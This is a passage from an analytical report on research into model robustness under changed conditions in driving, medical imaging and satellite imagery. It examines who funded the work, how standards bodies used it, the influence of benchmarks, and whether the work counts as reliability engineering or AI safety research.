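There is much better evidence that work continued in driving, medical imaging and satellite imagery. Researchers in all three fields published new methods and tests for changed conditions in 2025 and 2026. Driving researchers were still competing on the ACDC street photographs in September 2026. In satellite imagery, several groups compared how large pretrained models performed with new regions, sensors or damage. In medicine, reviewers collected tests of models at outside hospitals.

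Lin's figures for these fields add little here because they count every paper on an application, including those that do not test robustness to changed conditions. For example, a paper on outlining tumours in scans from a single hospital counts towards the medical imaging total. Lin also left out specialist journals and conferences, where much of the medical and satellite research appears.

Nobody seems to have counted the papers on distribution shift in each field year by year, so it is uncertain whether the work grew. In medicine it started from a low level. Fewer than one in five of the brain tumour studies in the 2026 review tested their model on outside data.

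### Who paid for the research

If products kept the subject alive, the companies that make them should have paid for some of it. In driving they did.

The clearest example is a pair of German projects that carmakers ran with suppliers and research institutes. KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") aimed to work out how a carmaker can argue from evidence that a learned component is safe. Volkswagen led it from July 2019 to June 2022, with 24 partners including BMW, Audi, Bosch and Continental. The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS was its scientific coordinator. The budget was €41 million, of which the federal government paid €19.2 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022).

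KI Delta Learning dealt directly with distribution shift. A "delta" is the difference between conditions a model already handles and new ones. The project ran from January 2020 to December 2022 and cost about €27 million, about €18 million of it from the government, according to *KI DeltaLearning*, a project page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Mercedes-Benz led the 17 partners, who produced 90 papers. *New and efficient AI training methods* (2023), from the University of Stuttgart, describes the university's work on the project, which included test-time adaptation.

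Public money covered just over half of the €68 million that the two projects cost. The partners presumably paid the remaining €31 million or so, which suggests they expected the work to have commercial use.

The carmakers' stated motive in KI Delta Learning was cost. A model trained for motorways in good weather needs retraining for motorways in rain, and the Stuttgart team called the development costs of this "extremely high". Porsche's *AI Delta Learning* gives the example of a stop sign that looks different from the ones a car has learned. The carmakers wanted to be able to teach the car only the new sign. This would make a reliable system cheaper to extend, which is a different aim from proving it safe. But the partners also wanted systems that cope better with unexpected situations.

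Toyota's European arm funded TRACE-Zürich, a project that supported two of the best-known works on changed conditions. One is the ACDC dataset, which researchers still use to compare driving models. *ACDC* (2021) acknowledges this support. The other is CoTTA, the 2022 method that started the study of continual test-time adaptation and that many later papers try to beat. CoTTA also had support from the Swiss National Science Foundation.

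Other papers had quite different funders:

- Englert and Dubbelman, who adapted large pretrained models to street scenes, had money from the European Union's chips programme, through a project called EdgeAI.
- *AR-TTA* (2023), on test-time adaptation, had money from Poland's National Science Centre and from an EU network on AI for sustainability.
- *MIC* (2022), which introduced masked-image consistency, had support from the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI and a gift from Facebook for research on robust perception.

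These five papers have closely related goals, but their funding came from programmes for chips, sustainability and safe AI. The programme names probably reflect which grants were open at the time, so they are weak evidence of a project's purpose. The sample is also small and was not chosen at random.

The timing of this evidence is a bigger problem for the claim that industry kept the research going after 2022. Both German projects ended that year, and the two Toyota-funded papers date from 2021 and 2022. These projects and papers are good evidence that carmakers cared about distribution shift before safety research turned to language models. There is less evidence from later years. It includes Bosch's support for the 2025 work on monitoring adapted models and a few of the public grants above, which did not come from carmakers.

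### What standards bodies and regulators used

KI Absicherung also linked research to standards, but the influence ran mostly from the researchers to the standard. The partners planned to take their results to the committee writing ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for learned components in cars. ISO published it in December 2024, two and a half years after the project ended, so it could not have forced carmakers to start research in 2019, though some may have expected rules and wanted to influence them.

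The United Nations body that regulates vehicles worked in a similar order. It set up an informal group on artificial intelligence because carmakers were presenting vehicles with learned safety functions, and the authorities that approve vehicles had no "frame of reference" for auditing how the carmakers had developed those functions. The founding proposal included a review of existing research and standards, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation.

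China gave the group five research papers in March 2026, all of them published earlier, as GlobalAutoRegs records:

| Paper | Date |
|---|---|
| *Uncertainty Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles* | July 2021 |
| *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* | September 2023 |
| *SOTIF Entropy* | January 2024 |
| *Autonomous Vehicles: A Critical Review (2004–2024)* | May 2025 |
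| *From Prediction to Planning* | October 2025 |

SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448. Judging by their titles, three of the papers are about measuring uncertainty or risk, one is about how surroundings affect a car's predictions, one is a general review, and none is about adapting a model to new conditions.

In May 2026 the group produced a draft guidance document that names these five papers and the founding proposal as its basis, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The draft lists distribution shift as a data management risk, and concept drift and "limited failure detection" as risks after release. An earlier catalogue from April had 23 risks, compared with 14 in the version that carmakers' and suppliers' associations proposed.

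This is good evidence that regulators use research on changed conditions, but weak evidence that they caused that research. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the parent body extended the group's mandate by a year in June 2026 and that a formal document is due in June 2027.

Researchers also take their work to regulators. According to Tsinghua University, its researcher Hong Wang presented an index for evaluating driving safety to a UN working party in Geneva in September 2025, as a member of the Chinese delegation. Because Wang represented both a research group and a government, it is hard to say which of them was demanding the work.

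Regulators matter more in medicine, because the FDA decides whether a product reaches the market. But it asks makers for evidence about a particular device and control over later changes, and does not commission new adaptation methods. If its demands drove academic research, far more studies would test their models at outside hospitals. Research on transfer also continued in satellite mapping, which has no comparable regulator.

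The third claim therefore holds only in part. Carmakers paid for some of the most influential work on driving, mainly to build products that work in more places at lower cost. Standards and regulators probably made testing and uncertainty estimation more valuable, but there is little sign that they sustained research on adaptation.

### Benchmark momentum

A research topic can also persist because it is easy to publish on, even if nobody needs the results. Once a public dataset, downloadable models and a table of earlier scores exist, a small team can change a method, test it and report a gain. The next team then adds its own row to the table.

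*Controllable Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) is an example of robustness research that needs little equipment. The paper presents a variation on CoTTA and compares it with nine earlier methods and the unadapted model. It uses three sets of artificially damaged photographs, the same pretrained networks as previous studies, and a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It may well be a sound contribution, but its tests are not tied to a product or a setting where one would be used.

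CoTTA had set the pattern, although a carmaker partly funded it. Four of its five tests used artificially corrupted photographs. In the fifth, the model saw 400 street images each of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated this sequence ten times, though real weather does not change in a fixed order.

The survey by Maharana and colleagues shows where later researchers concentrated. The number of adaptation methods in each of its comparisons is as follows.

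| Test | Images | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Small damaged photographs, 10 classes | 23 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Small damaged photographs, 100 classes | 18 |
| ImageNet-C | Larger damaged photographs, 1,000 classes | 11 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | Street scenes in bad weather | 7 |

The survey concentrates on image recognition, which partly explains the imbalance. Still, more than three times as many methods used the smallest, least demanding images as used street scenes. Maharana and colleagues add that methods can implicitly exploit the fixed order of the corruptions, and they warn against treating the scores as a measure of how well a model would adapt in general.

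Product demand does not seem to be the main force behind this research, because the standard adaptation tests leave out much of what products need. KI Delta Learning's partners listed new sensors, other countries, rural roads, and new kinds of traffic such as e-scooters and cargo bikes, but the tests cover mostly weather and image damage. They also omit the deadline a moving car imposes, which Sreeram's group found could reverse the ranking of methods.

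The history of ACDC supports the same conclusion. Most later papers that use it report only mIoU, the metric in existing results tables, and omit its score for marking unclear regions as uncertain, which would be valuable to a carmaker. Researchers kept competing on mIoU even after the typical gain from a new method had shrunk to about a point.

Test-time adaptation papers also seem to have little contact with safety standards. Maharana and colleagues name driving as a motive, noting that a car at 60 mph covers roughly 30 metres during a one-second delay, and they list use in safety-critical applications among the open problems. But they mention no safety standard when they set out the field's motives, tests and future directions. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a maker to evaluate an updated model before releasing it, which is probably the largest obstacle to using test-time adaptation in cars. Its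 absence from their discussion suggests that the field does not work to carmakers' requirements.

Demand and momentum can work together. Funding from Toyota helped create ACDC, and academic competition kept people using it. Momentum explains the pattern of work on test-time adaptation better than demand does, but it explains much less about medical validation or accident investigations, where someone has to decide whether a particular product is good enough to use.

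### Sorting the work by purpose, funder and venue

Much of the work is neither clearly reliability engineering nor clearly general AI safety research.

| Work | Purpose | Funder | Where the results went | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KI Absicherung | Evidence that learned car components are safe | German government and partners | Standards committees | Reliability engineering, with a claim to safety research |
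| KI Delta Learning | Cheaper extension to new conditions | German government and partners | 90 papers | Product development |
| *ACDC* | A test of driving vision in bad conditions | Toyota | Public benchmark | Benchmark research that serves a product |
| *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* | Stable adaptation during use | Toyota and Swiss public money | Research benchmarks | Benchmark research |
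| *MIC* | Better adaptation before release | Safe-AI network and Facebook | Research benchmarks | Benchmark research with a safety funder |

The term "reliability engineering" fits work like the breast-screening tests in St. Gallen and London, NHTSA's questions about how soon Tesla's software detects fog, and the Fibresolve update, which had pass marks fixed in advance. It doesn't fit a method that cuts errors on damaged photographs from 16% to 14%, because nobody had set a requirement for the method to meet. If the term included such methods, it would cover any attempt to make a model more accurate.

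Several cases count as both reliability engineering and AI safety research. KI Absicherung is the clearest. Its partners developed their safety-case method for cars, but the form of argument is not specific to cars, and safety cases are also part of DeepMind's plan for far more capable AI. Research on uncertainty also fits both. A car that can detect when its vision is failing is a better product, and detecting poor performance was one of the two abilities that the 2016 agenda set as goals for AI systems in general. The alarm for adapted models, which Bosch supported, is another example.

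*MIC* is harder to classify. A network with "secure and safe AI" in its name helped fund it, and the method works beyond driving. It raised average accuracy on VisDA-2017, which tests adaptation from synthetic to real pictures of objects such as planes and knives, from 89.8% to 92.8%. But the paper presents a way to use context when labelling images, and it measures success by accuracy alone. If AI safety is defined by aims, the classification depends on whether the method's makers wanted to prevent harm, which a funding acknowledgement can't establish.

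The US National Science Foundation set up the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two philanthropic funders that also support research on catastrophic risks from AI. It pays for work on the safety of systems with learned components in general. The programme is evidence against a clean split between engineers who care about products and safety researchers who care about advanced AI, although one programme can't show where most of the research went.

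Some methods from vision have also moved into more general systems. Niu and colleagues treat test-time adaptation as part of a wider study of AI systems that improve themselves during use, including language models and agents. In this branch of robustness research, some of the same people are bringing the ideas from vision to general systems. Two members of the group, Shuaicheng Niu and Yunbei Zhang, had worked on the survey by Maharana and colleagues a few months earlier, and Niu had developed EATA and SAR, two standard methods for vision models.

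Maharana and colleagues describe how similar the methods are. TTRL, one approach to training language models during use, has the model answer a question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. If the model answers 12 five times and 15 three times, training rewards 12, and the model becomes more confident in a mistake when the right answer is 15. Entropy minimisation has the same weakness. Maharana and colleagues suggest that lessons from vision about forgetting and accumulated errors could help these language models when the kind of question keeps changing.

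But the purpose changed. TTRL is capability research that aims for higher scores on mathematics benchmarks. Learning during use still raises safety questions, because an attacker could feed a system inputs designed to corrupt it, and the system would then fail other users. Maharana and colleagues list this danger, and the need for models that recognise when they should not adapt, as directions for future work.

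The fourth claim is therefore too simple. Most of the work on approving, monitoring and investigating real products, especially in cars and hospitals, is reliability engineering. Research on adaptation is mostly benchmark research, some of it funded by industry. A smaller body of work on uncertainty, monitoring and safety arguments could also serve AI safety in general, but so far people have applied it mainly to products.
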